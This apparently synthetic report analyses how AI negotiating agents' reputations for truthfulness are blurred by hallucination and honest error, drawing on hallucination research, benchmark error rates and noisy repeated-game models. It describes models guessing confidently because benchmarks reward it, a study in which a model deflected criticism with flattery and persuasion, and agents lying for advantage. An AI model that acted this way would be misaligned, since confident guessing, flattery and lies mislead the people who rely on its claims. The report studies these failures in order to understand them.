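# Honest error and hallucination as noise in reputations for truthfulness

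## Lies, mistakes and confabulation as a counterpart sees them

An agent's reputation for truthfulness is what others believe, from its record, about how likely it is to tell the truth. Buyers rely on such reputations when they have to take a seller's word for something they cannot inspect. The record is harder to interpret when the parties are AI agents (programs that run on language models and act for a person or firm, the agent's principal), because these agents can say false things without any wish to deceive. Punishing every false statement will ruin honest agents that make mistakes, but if mistakes are excused, liars can claim that their lies were mistakes.

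Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, both AI systems, negotiate every week. The seller's agent makes claims about stock, delivery dates and rival offers. The buyer's agent is the counterpart, the party that hears a claim and decides whether to rely on it. It can check some of the claims later. One week the seller's agent says that 40 units are in stock when there are only 12. The buyer's agent orders 30, turns down another supplier, and receives 12.

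### What could have gone wrong

The seller's agent may have read 12 in the stock file and said 40 because the true number would have lost the order. That would be a lie, a statement the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. Or the agent may have made an honest error, reading the line for another size of the same product and believing 40 was the right number. Or its query to the stock file may have come back empty, and the language model wrote "40 units" anyway because a sentence of that kind normally has a number in it. This is usually called hallucination or confabulation, meaning that a language model produces a fluent false statement without support in its input or in fact, and with no evident aim to deceive.

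A statement is reckless if the speaker presents it as fact without a settled belief about whether it is true. An agent that never looked at the file and said 40 because buyers like definite answers would fit this definition. So, arguably, would the agent whose query came back empty. Whether one calls that second case hallucination or recklessness depends largely on whether one thinks language models have beliefs at all.

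The agent may also have reported the file correctly, but the file was three days old. In that case the agent made an honest error and the fault lies with its principal. Worse, a seller who notices that stale files win orders can leave them stale and so deceive buyers through an honest agent.

Whether the seller's agent lied, made a mistake or confabulated, the buyer's agent sees a message with the number 40 in it and then a delivery of 12. The wording of the message is little help, because current models are fluent by default and a confidently stated falsehood gives the reader no cue to check it, as Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. Asking the seller's agent to explain itself may not help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a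 model's output, and the model met their objections with flattery and other persuasion techniques. A liar would do much the same. An apology is equally uninformative, since a liar can just as easily call the 40 a glitch. The law grades false statements by the speaker's fault, and researchers have methods for finding out what a model believed, but a buyer's agent halfway through a week's trading has no court to turn to and no access to the seller's model.

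### Why language models state falsehoods

Hallucinations are not rare, so a buyer can't safely assume that nearly every false claim is a lie. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives a good account of why they are not rare. *Nature* published a revised version the following spring.

The account begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text by assigning probabilities to possible strings of words. Suppose, generously, that the text contains no errors at all. One might expect a good imitation to contain none either. To show that it will, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random,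 and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test. If it gives an item a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods), that counts as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". They then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" for "is it valid"), and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. If we ignore the last two terms, the rate at which a model writes false statements is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements.

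The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the model gave those statements too much or too little probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its score on the training objective.

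A model is more likely to misjudge arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, than spelling, which follows patterns it can learn. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of falsehood is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of things seen only once in a sample. Country capitals appear throughout the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

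A stock count is an extreme example of an arbitrary fact. It changes daily and appears in no training text, so the seller's agent can't have learned it in pretraining and can get it only from the seller's file.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system which looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated imitation of human text, but few buyers would object. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove falsehoods, yet many survive.

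Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, as many school exams do. A right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a decent answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favors the versions that guess.

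In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The published scores imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cares about its place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave the safeguard out.

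Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), answering beats abstaining only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the expected score, p − 3(1 − p), is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. Reputation penalises a seller's agent in a similar way. The agent loses future orders if it makes a false claim and may lose the current one if it says "let me check", so how sure it has to be before it names a number depends partly on how severe the buyer's rule is.

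The argument about exams concerns the later stages of training and the choice between finished models. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, objects that training does penalise bad guesses, since the objective that rewards right predictions also marks down wrong ones, but this describes pretraining. A better objection is that developers are free to choose which leaderboard scores to pursue, and several of the people making the exam argument worked for one of the largest developers.

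### Error, bluff or guess

Kalai and colleagues liken the model to a student who bluffs, and bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest student would write "sometime in autumn". The comparison holds only in part. The student knows that he is bluffing and wants the examiner to mistake his answer for knowledge, whereas someone who makes an honest error believes what he says. A trained guess looks like a bluff and has survived training for the same reason that bluffing survives in schools, but nobody has shown that the model intends to fool the examiner. The answer 40 is not a lie, because it may be the model's best estimate. It is also a poor example of honest error, because nothing made 40 likely and the answer could have indicated that.

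People disagree about what to call a model's false statements, and the choice matters because each word implies a view of who is at fault. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, argues that "hallucination" makes an ordinary strategy look like madness. Models guess because training rewarded lucky guesses. He first wanted to call hallucinations lies, because researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates find active features related to deception. Friends talked him out of it, since the model is giving its best guess and has no better answer to hide. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace networking blog, suggests that the word suits the companies selling the models because a hallucination is something one is not responsible for.

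Several of Alexander's readers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for what some patients with brain damage do when they fill a gap in memory with an invented story and believe it. One of them quotes a definition from the neuroscience literature, "honest lying". The same reader responds to the point about deception features that, in people, brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person vouches equally for both, so an internal difference does not establish that the speaker knows a statement is false. This seems right, and it leaves Alexander's "guess" as a good description of how the behaviour arose but a weaker one of what the model is doing when it produces a particular falsehood.

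Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means either. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought confident errors should be separated from expressions of uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues propose sorting confident errors by asking the model the same question in other words, without adding hints, and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If some version brings out the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If every version brings out a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation, a word this report uses in its broader sense everywhere else. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings.

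The distinction is useful to whoever has to repair the model, since the available fixes work much better on semantic illusions. It helps a counterpart less, because both kinds of error can look like lying. An agent that gives the same false figure however the buyer phrases the question resembles a liar who sticks to the story. If the figure changes from 40 to 12 when the buyer rewords the question, the agent resembles a liar who gives way under questioning.

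### How often current models err

The buyer's agent can better judge a false claim if it has an estimate of the honest error rate, e, which is the share of an honest agent's claims that are false. An agent that says "I don't know" has made no claim, so the useful tests for estimating e count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

One of these is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the share of questions that each model answers correctly and a net score, the share right minus the share wrong. Subtracting the net score from the share right therefore gives the share wrong. Artificial Analysis published the same two figures for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, on an earlier version of the test. Developers also report such tests in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities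 and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions that the model answered without web search. The table puts these results beside the GPT-5 result from Kalai and colleagues. The last column corresponds to e.

| Model, date | Test | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Wrong, as share of answers given |
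|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, February 2026 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), October 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), October 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 7% |

The Gemini row takes slightly more arithmetic because it combines the net score of 54 with a published "hallucination rate" of 11%. Of the two October models, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer far more often. About one in fourteen of Gemini's answers is wrong, compared with one in four of Fable's.

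Applying any of these rates to the seller's agent would be a mistake, because test designers deliberately choose hard questions. When Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Error rates in ordinary use look much lower. AIGazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, says 0.8% of claims were wrong on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. It also says 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, so the rate also depends on whether one counts claims or messages. If errors were independent, a 0.8% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 5.5% of messages that made seven claims each.

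Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the answers that were not right, which measures how often a model answers when it should have declined to. On that definition, Fable's 22% becomes roughly 69%. A model can have a low rate while knowing very little. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also rise as a model improves. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, which it called the most capable model then available, had a rate of 50% because it answers more often when unsure.

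Instructions also change the error rate. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of questions wrongly and 16.0% correctly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. When they told the same model that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, wrong answers rose to 76.7% and correct answers to 21.8%. A seller who instructs its agent to "always give the customer a definite figure" has therefore chosen a high error rate, but can still truthfully call each false figure a hallucination.

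So the buyer's agent has to estimate e, the honest error rate, from this seller's own claims on this kind of question. But those claims include any lies the seller has told, and every lie that passes for an error makes e look higher than it is.

### What gets into the record, and the two mistakes of a reputation rule

Some false claims are never discovered. If the buyer's agent had ordered only 10 units that Tuesday, all 10 would have arrived and the false claim of 40 would have passed for true. The exposure rate, c, is the chance that someone later finds a false claim to be false. The false alarm rate, a, is the chance that a true claim is recorded as false. This would happen if there really had been 40 units but the carrier lost 18 of the 30 ordered, because the buyer's agent would have received only 12. Undetected false claims and false alarms are both noise, meaning anything that makes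 an honest agent look dishonest or a dishonest one look honest.

An honest agent then gets a bad mark on any given claim with probability ec + (1 − e)a. The next table gives this probability for some invented values, both for an honest agent and for a dishonest one that lies in 20 of every 100 claims and errs at the rate e in the other 80. It assumes that a lie is as likely to be discovered as an error.

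| e | c | a | Bad marks per 100 claims, honest agent | Bad marks per 100 claims, lying agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0% | 0.9 | 18.7 |
| 7% | 50% | 2% | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 24% | 50% | 2% | 13.5 | 20.8 |
| 7% | 10% | 2% | 2.6 | 4.0 |

With an accurate model and thorough checking, the liar is easy to spot. In the middle rows it is much harder to spot, and an honest agent with an error rate of 24% gets nearly as many bad marks as a liar whose underlying model errs 7% of the time. A buyer who counts marks without knowing which model each agent uses will treat the two alike. In the bottom row, where few falsehoods are detected, nearly three quarters of the honest agent's bad marks are for claims that were true. A careful liar would do better than these figures indicate, because it can save its lies for claims the buyer can't check, such as what a rival has offered.

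A reputation rule turns such marks into a decision to trust or not, and it can go wrong in two ways. It can condemn an honest agent, so that the agent loses business and the buyer loses a sound supplier, or it can clear a liar, which lets the lying continue. In the second row of the table, if the buyer's agent looks at ten claims and stops dealing with any seller after one bad mark, it condemns 42% of honest agents and clears 21% of liars. If it waits for two bad marks, it condemns only 10% of honest agents but clears 57% of liars.

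With the same evidence, moving the line to spare more honest agents also spares more liars. Psychologists know this trade-off from signal-detection theory, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten applies it to memory, which can produce a false recollection or fail to produce a true one. The seller's agent faces a similar trade-off when it decides whether to name a figure or say that it does not know.

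The buyer needs better evidence to reduce both mistakes at once, which means more checking, cleaner records or agents that err less. With the values in the top row of the table, a buyer who stops after one bad mark in ten claims condemns about 9% of honest agents and clears about 13% of liars.

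## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors

The sellers in these calculations lied at a fixed rate, whatever the buyer's rule. A real seller's agent would probably lie more under a laxer rule, and the buyer's agent might lie in return. The standard model of such a relationship is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round.

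Suppose the buyer's agent makes claims too, about how much it will order next month, and the seller plans production around them. Cooperating means saying what one believes, and defecting means lying. If both agents are honest in a given week, each earns 3 points (R, the reward). If only one lies, the liar earns 5 (T, the temptation) and the other earns 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). If both lie, each earns 1 (P, the punishment). Lying earns more that week whatever the other agent does, so two agents that met only once would both lie. Agents that expect to meet again can make honesty worthwhile by threatening to retaliate.

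The best-known strategy for punishing defection is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which no errors altered the programs' moves.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Now suppose an agent that means to tell the truth sometimes says something false. Game theorists call this an implementation error, and the term covers both honest errors and hallucinations. In this example, both agents play tit for tat, and the seller's agent makes one mistake in week 2.

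| Week | Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Points (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | honest | 3, 3 |
| 2 | false by mistake | honest | 5, 0 |
| 3 | honest | lies in return | 0, 5 |
| 4 | lies in return | honest | 5, 0 |
| 5 | honest | lies in return | 0, 5 |

In week 3 the seller's agent is honest because the buyer's agent was honest in week 2, while the buyer's agent lies because it heard a falsehood. After that they swap roles every week, and each averages 2.5 points instead of 3.

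The alternation lasts until another mistake occurs. If an intended lie comes out true (the seller's agent says 40 to deceive, but an unexpected delivery has just made 40 correct), both claims are true that week and both agents go back to making honest claims. If the honest claim comes out false, both claims are false that week. Both agents then lie every week, each earning 1 point a week, until another mistake restarts the alternation.

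If both agents play tit for tat and every intended move goes wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, then in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. For any given pattern of errors in a week, no two of the previous week's outcomes lead to the same outcome. So if all four are equally likely one week, they are equally likely the next, and because errors can eventually lead from any outcome to any other, no other split can last. Each agent therefore averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. This average does not depend on e. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise shows that the performance of tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

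The error rate determines how quickly claims become less reliable. The chance that a given claim in week n is true is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 91% in week ten and 67% after a year. With an error rate of 7%, it is already 61% in week ten. Two agents with accurate models could use tit for tat without much harm in a short relationship.

The equal split also depends on errors running in both directions. In trade they mostly run in one, because honest claims often turn out false but lies rarely come true by accident. If lies never come true, a feud never ends, and the chance of a true claim in week n is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 7%, that chance falls to 48% by week ten and 2% by the end of the year. Eventually both agents lie every week, though neither ever set out to deceive the other except in retaliation.

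### How much a buyer can excuse

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity, and he shows that a player can do this without becoming exploitable. The payoffs determine how much generosity is safe. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) later ran a computer tournament with noise in which tit for tat did rather poorly, while strategies that returned more cooperation than they received did well.

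Suppose the buyer's agent excuses each false claim with probability g and otherwise retaliates in the following week. A seller's agent that lies once and then returns to honesty gains T − R in the week of the lie. A week later, with probability 1 − g, it meets retaliation and earns S instead of R. So a single lie doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), which means g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

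The seller's agent might instead lie every week. It then earns T whenever the buyer's agent excuses it and P whenever the buyer's agent retaliates, an average of gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than the R it would earn from honesty as long as

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The buyer has to deter both kinds of seller, so g cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the buyer can excuse at most one false claim in three.

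If both agents excuse a third of falsehoods, one mistake leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. With an error rate of 1% in both directions, 97% of claims are true in the long run and each agent averages 2.97 points a week, compared with 2.25 for two strict agents.

The calculation assumes that errors are rare and that next week's profit matters as much as this week's. If there is only a 7/8 chance that the relationship will last another week, retaliation is less of a threat, and the limit falls from 33% to 24%.

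In money, suppose that the false claim of 40 units brings the seller an extra $200 and that a week of retaliation costs it $300. These are the same proportions as before, so the buyer can again excuse one false claim in three, provided it discovers all of them. It usually won't. With an exposure rate of c and a false alarm rate of a, lying instead of making a true claim raises the chance of retaliation by only (1 − g)(c − a), and the limit becomes

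g ≤ 1 − 200/(300(c − a)).

If the buyer discovers 90% of false claims and wrongly marks 2% of true ones, it can safely excuse 24% of false claims. If it discovers only half, lying is profitable even when the buyer retaliates against every falsehood it finds, so it would have to retaliate for longer. To excuse a third of false claims, it would need a punishment costing the seller $625, or a little over two weeks of retaliation. Honest agents would also face this heavier penalty whenever the buyer found one of their errors and did not excuse it.

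Such a rule has two practical difficulties. First, the profit from a lie varies from order to order, and the seller's agent knows which orders are large. If the buyer sets g for a typical week, the seller can profit by being honest about small orders and lying about a big one, so leniency should shrink as the stakes rise. Second, the excuses have to be unpredictable. If the buyer's agent excused every third falsehood, the seller's agent could save its lies for those occasions.

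Leniency may also be a poor way to start in a market full of liars. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied how generous cooperation could evolve among competing strategies. In Discover's account of their work, generous strategies could not have become established without help from harsher ones, which later disappeared.

### Accepting the punishment

A lenient buyer lets some lies go unpunished. Contrite tit for tat ends feuds without doing so, by giving each player a standing that can be good or bad. A player falls into bad standing by defecting against someone in good standing, and recovers by cooperating. Players in good standing defect only against players in bad standing, while a player in bad standing cooperates whatever the other player does.

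When the seller's agent makes its mistake in week 2, it falls into bad standing. In week 3 the buyer's agent retaliates, but the seller's agent stays honest, accepts the loss and recovers its standing. In week 4 both are honest again. A deliberate liar would be treated the same way, and would end up worse off because it would gain 2 points in the week of the lie and lose 3 in the next. The buyer's agent never has to decide whether the false claim was a lie or a mistake, which makes contrition unusually well suited to language models. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found that the strategy is as good as tit for tat at invading a population of defectors and much better at overcoming implementation errors between players who both use it.

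Contrite tit for tat works only if both sides agree on who erred. Suppose the seller's agent reports its stock truthfully in week 2, but the carrier loses part of the order. The buyer's agent judges the report false and retaliates with a lie in week 3. The seller's agent told the truth, so it treats this lie as unprovoked and retaliates in week 4. By then the buyer's agent considers the matter settled, so it treats the retaliation as a new offence, and the alternating retaliation of ordinary tit for tat starts again. Game theorists call the original misjudgment an error of perception, and Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit for tat cannot persist if players make such errors as well.

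Hallucination makes agreement harder because an agent that invents a stock figure has no reason to think it did anything wrong. It could accept the buyer's word, but then a dishonest buyer could invent complaints and collect the repayment. Letting both sides inspect a stock file and a delivery receipt would be safer. Where reputations pass through third parties, even more people have to agree about what happened.

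### What people do when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people play the game with noise. They recruited 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory and paired them anonymously by computer. After each round the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another, so an interaction typically lasted about eight rounds. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In the main sessions the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's actual move and not the intended one, much as a buyer sees a false claim without knowing whether it was an honest error.

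The next table gives results from each session's last four interactions, when participants had some experience. Leniency is the share of cases in which a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is the share of cases in which a player who had answered defection with defection resumed cooperating.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
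|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The paper puts leniency in the first row at 17% in the text and 29% in a table, both far below those in the other rows. Noise made people more lenient, and many said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. At the lower error rate of 1/16, cooperation was as common as with no errors.

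Fudenberg and colleagues fitted 20 candidate strategies to the moves that players had intended, to find out which ones people were using, and then simulated what each would earn against the mix they found. When the benefits of cooperation were highest, the best strategy in use was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. It earned 29.7 points per interaction. Strict tit for tat earned 29.0, so its long-run weakness hardly mattered over eight rounds with mostly lenient partners. Never cooperating again after a single defection, which is something like a buyer dropping a supplier for good after one false claim, earned only 24.0. Always defecting earned 21.0.

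Leniency seems to have mattered more than forgiveness. When the benefit was twice the cost, the best strategy in use tolerated isolated defections but never cooperated again after two consecutive rounds that each included a defection. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, leniency was a mistake, since constant defection earned 3.7 points and tit for two tats earned 1.5.

Some participants reported that they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would mistake the defections for errors, much as a liar might claim to have hallucinated. This was rare, and the simplest form of it accounted for no more than about 2% of players in any session. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player could also have exploited the lenient majority by defecting in the first round and then playing a lenient strategy, though hardly anyone tried it. This would have earned 5.3% more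 than the best cooperative strategy when benefits were twice the cost, but only 0.2% more when benefits were highest.

We shouldn't count on the same restraint from AI agents whose developers train them for profit. Tit for two tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it did much worse in the second, where some rival programs exploited its leniency. A buyer that ignores every isolated falsehood can be cheated every other week by a seller that has worked out the rule. Random leniency below the limit derived above doesn't have this problem. Fudenberg and colleagues found that their participants relied mostly on the last two or three rounds, with no significant sign that any of them judged a partner by its share of defections over the whole interaction.

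Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the data after adding a candidate strategy called Payback, which closely resembles contrition. After a one-sided defection, a player using Payback defects if they were the victim and cooperates if they were the offender. Once the victim has punished the offender, both go back to cooperating. With Payback included, the estimated share of players using tit for tat fell to zero in four of the six versions of the experiment, and Payback's share was between 7% and 17%. The lenient strategies kept most of their share. So some people who had appeared to be copying their partner's last move were probably accepting punishment for their own slips. They could do so because the computer told them when they had slipped.

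The two papers disagree about the sessions with the lowest benefits. Fudenberg and colleagues state that constant defection is the only equilibrium there, meaning the only arrangement that neither player would gain by leaving. Bigoni and colleagues show that Payback is another. By their formulas, a player who defects while both are cooperating can expect about 6.42 points over the rest of the game, compared with 6.47 for cooperating, so they appear to be right, though by a small margin. Their analysis also helps explain why so few people cooperated in those sessions. Payback would have been the better choice only for someone who expected at least 81% of partners to use it and the rest to defect constantly. When the benefit rose to twice the cost, that threshold fell to 40%.

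### When players can see what was intended

If leniency is a response to not knowing what a partner meant, people should need less of it once they know. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested this in *It's the thought that counts*, with the same continuation probability of 7/8 and the same error rate of 1/8. In the new sessions, the computer showed each player both the partner's chosen move and the move that resulted. Using some of the earlier data, Rand and colleagues compared these sessions with sessions where intentions stayed hidden and sessions without errors, covering 338 people in all.

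When benefits were four times the cost, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors. With errors, they cooperated 75% of the time if they could see intentions and 59% if they could not. When benefits were 1.5 times the cost, the corresponding figures were 49%, 60% and 32%, though the gap between 49% and 60% could be due to chance. Seeing intentions prevented more or less all of the drop in cooperation that errors caused.

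When a partner's intention differed from the result, players' next move matched the intention 82% of the time. With the higher benefits, where leniency had been most common, the lenient share of cooperative strategies fell from 81% to 59%. This suggests that much of the earlier leniency had been a way of coping with uncertainty about what the partner meant.

A minority still took results into account, but how they did so depended on the stakes. With low benefits, about 15% of players used a strategy that held both accidental and deliberate defections against their partner. With high benefits, about 19% overlooked an attempted defection if an error turned it into cooperation. A buyer's agent that did the same would excuse a seller who lied about having 40 units if 40 units then turned up.

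How people hear about an error may also affect how they judge it. In a follow-up with 96 people recruited online, Rand and colleagues described the same random process in two ways and asked how intentional a bad result was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.3 when participants were told that the computer had changed the player's choice, and 3.3 when they were told that the player had chosen between two lotteries with the same odds. The dispute over whether a model "hallucinates" or "guesses" involves a similar difference in description.

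In these sessions, a computer told players what their partners had intended, at no charge and without error, but a buyer's agent has only the seller's word about what the seller intended.

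## Shared reputations when observers make mistakes

A buyer's agent that can't see what a seller intended can still ask how the seller has treated other buyers. Sharing reputations in this way supports what game theorists call indirect reciprocity, in which an agent behaves well towards one party because third parties will hear about it and treat the agent well in return. A shared record gives a buyer far more evidence than its own orders could, but it also includes the mistakes of everyone who contributes to it.

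Suppose four AI agents, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, buy from and sell to one another. All four follow the same rule of dealing honestly with agents in good standing and refusing to deal with the rest. An agent loses its good standing if it refuses to deal with an agent in good standing, but not if it refuses one in bad standing. In week 1 Ash promises Birch 40 units in good faith, but the carrier loses most of them. Birch concludes that Ash lied and warns Cedar, who believes the warning. Dogwood has just received an order from Ash exactly as promised, so it still thinks well of Ash.

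| Week | What happens | Who marks down whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of Ash's delivery to Birch goes missing | Birch and Cedar mark down Ash |
| 2 | Cedar refuses to deal with Ash | Ash and Dogwood mark down Cedar |
| 3 | Dogwood refuses to deal with Cedar | Birch and Cedar mark down Dogwood |
| 4 | Birch refuses to deal with Dogwood | Ash and Dogwood mark down Birch |

After four weeks, the market has split into two groups that won't trade with each other, even though nobody has lied and every agent has applied the rule correctly to what it believed.

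### Public and private assessment

The split depends on the agents disagreeing about Ash. If one registry issued a single verdict on Ash and everyone accepted it, all four agents would think badly of Ash in week 2, and nobody would object when Cedar refused to deal with it. Ash would lose some business unfairly, then recover its reputation by dealing honestly. Theorists call this public assessment. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad.

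Honest errors and hallucinations can also start a disagreement between observers under private assessment. A large order may expose a false stock claim that a small order leaves hidden, so two buyers can have good grounds for different opinions of Ash. They may also disagree if both discover the falsehood but only one accepts the explanation that the model hallucinated.

### The leading eight

Most models of indirect reciprocity use the donation game. In each round, one player (the donor) decides whether to give up some of their own payoff so that another player (the recipient) gains a larger benefit, and observers then update their opinion of the donor. A seller's agent that admits to having only 12 units similarly gives up part of an order and saves the buyer a larger loss.

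The simplest way to judge donors is image scoring, which raises a donor's reputation for helping and lowers it for refusing, whoever the recipient is. Refusing to help a cheat damages a player's own score, so players have a reason not to punish cheats. More complex norms therefore also use the recipient's reputation, and some use the donor's previous reputation as well.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the norms of this kind in which a player is either good or bad, a total of 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for choosing one's own action. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, maintain full cooperation under public assessment and keep out players who never help. Under all eight, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing to help one counts as bad. They differ in how behaviour towards bad recipients is judged, for example whether a bad player regains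 a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight under private assessment. In their main simulations, 50 players each chose one of three strategies: a leading-eight norm, always cooperating or always defecting. A donor who helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 5. Each player who wasn't involved in an interaction had a 90% chance of seeing it, and everyone who learned of the donor's action had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. The players never compared opinions. Players occasionally copied someone who was earning more and, very rarely, tried a strategy at random. The table gives the share of time the population spent on each strategy.

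| Norm | Followed the norm | Always defected | Always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 65.8% | 4.3% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| L7 (staying) | 24.4% | 70.1% | 5.5% |
| L8 (judging) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

L3 to L6 failed because they let a bad player regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player, which defectors could do whenever they met each other. In a separate simulation with equal numbers of norm-followers, defectors and unconditional cooperators, followers of these four norms regarded 31% to 50% of the defectors as good. L8's result looks better than it is, because its followers came to regard everyone as bad and so never helped anyone.

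With L1 and L7, unconditional cooperators spread among the norm's followers, defectors then exploited the cooperators, and eventually the norm returned and the cycle repeated. Only L2 persisted, and even then average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. When every player followed L2 and saw every interaction, cooperation still fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. Hilbe and colleagues attribute this to how long L2 takes to settle a disagreement. A population that follows L2 always recovers from a single disagreement, but more errors can accumulate before it does.

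Stern judging had been among the most successful norms under public assessment, but with private opinions and noise, its followers ended up judging everyone more or less at random. A strict rule that works well in a central registry could therefore do a lot of damage if each buyer applied it to its own records.

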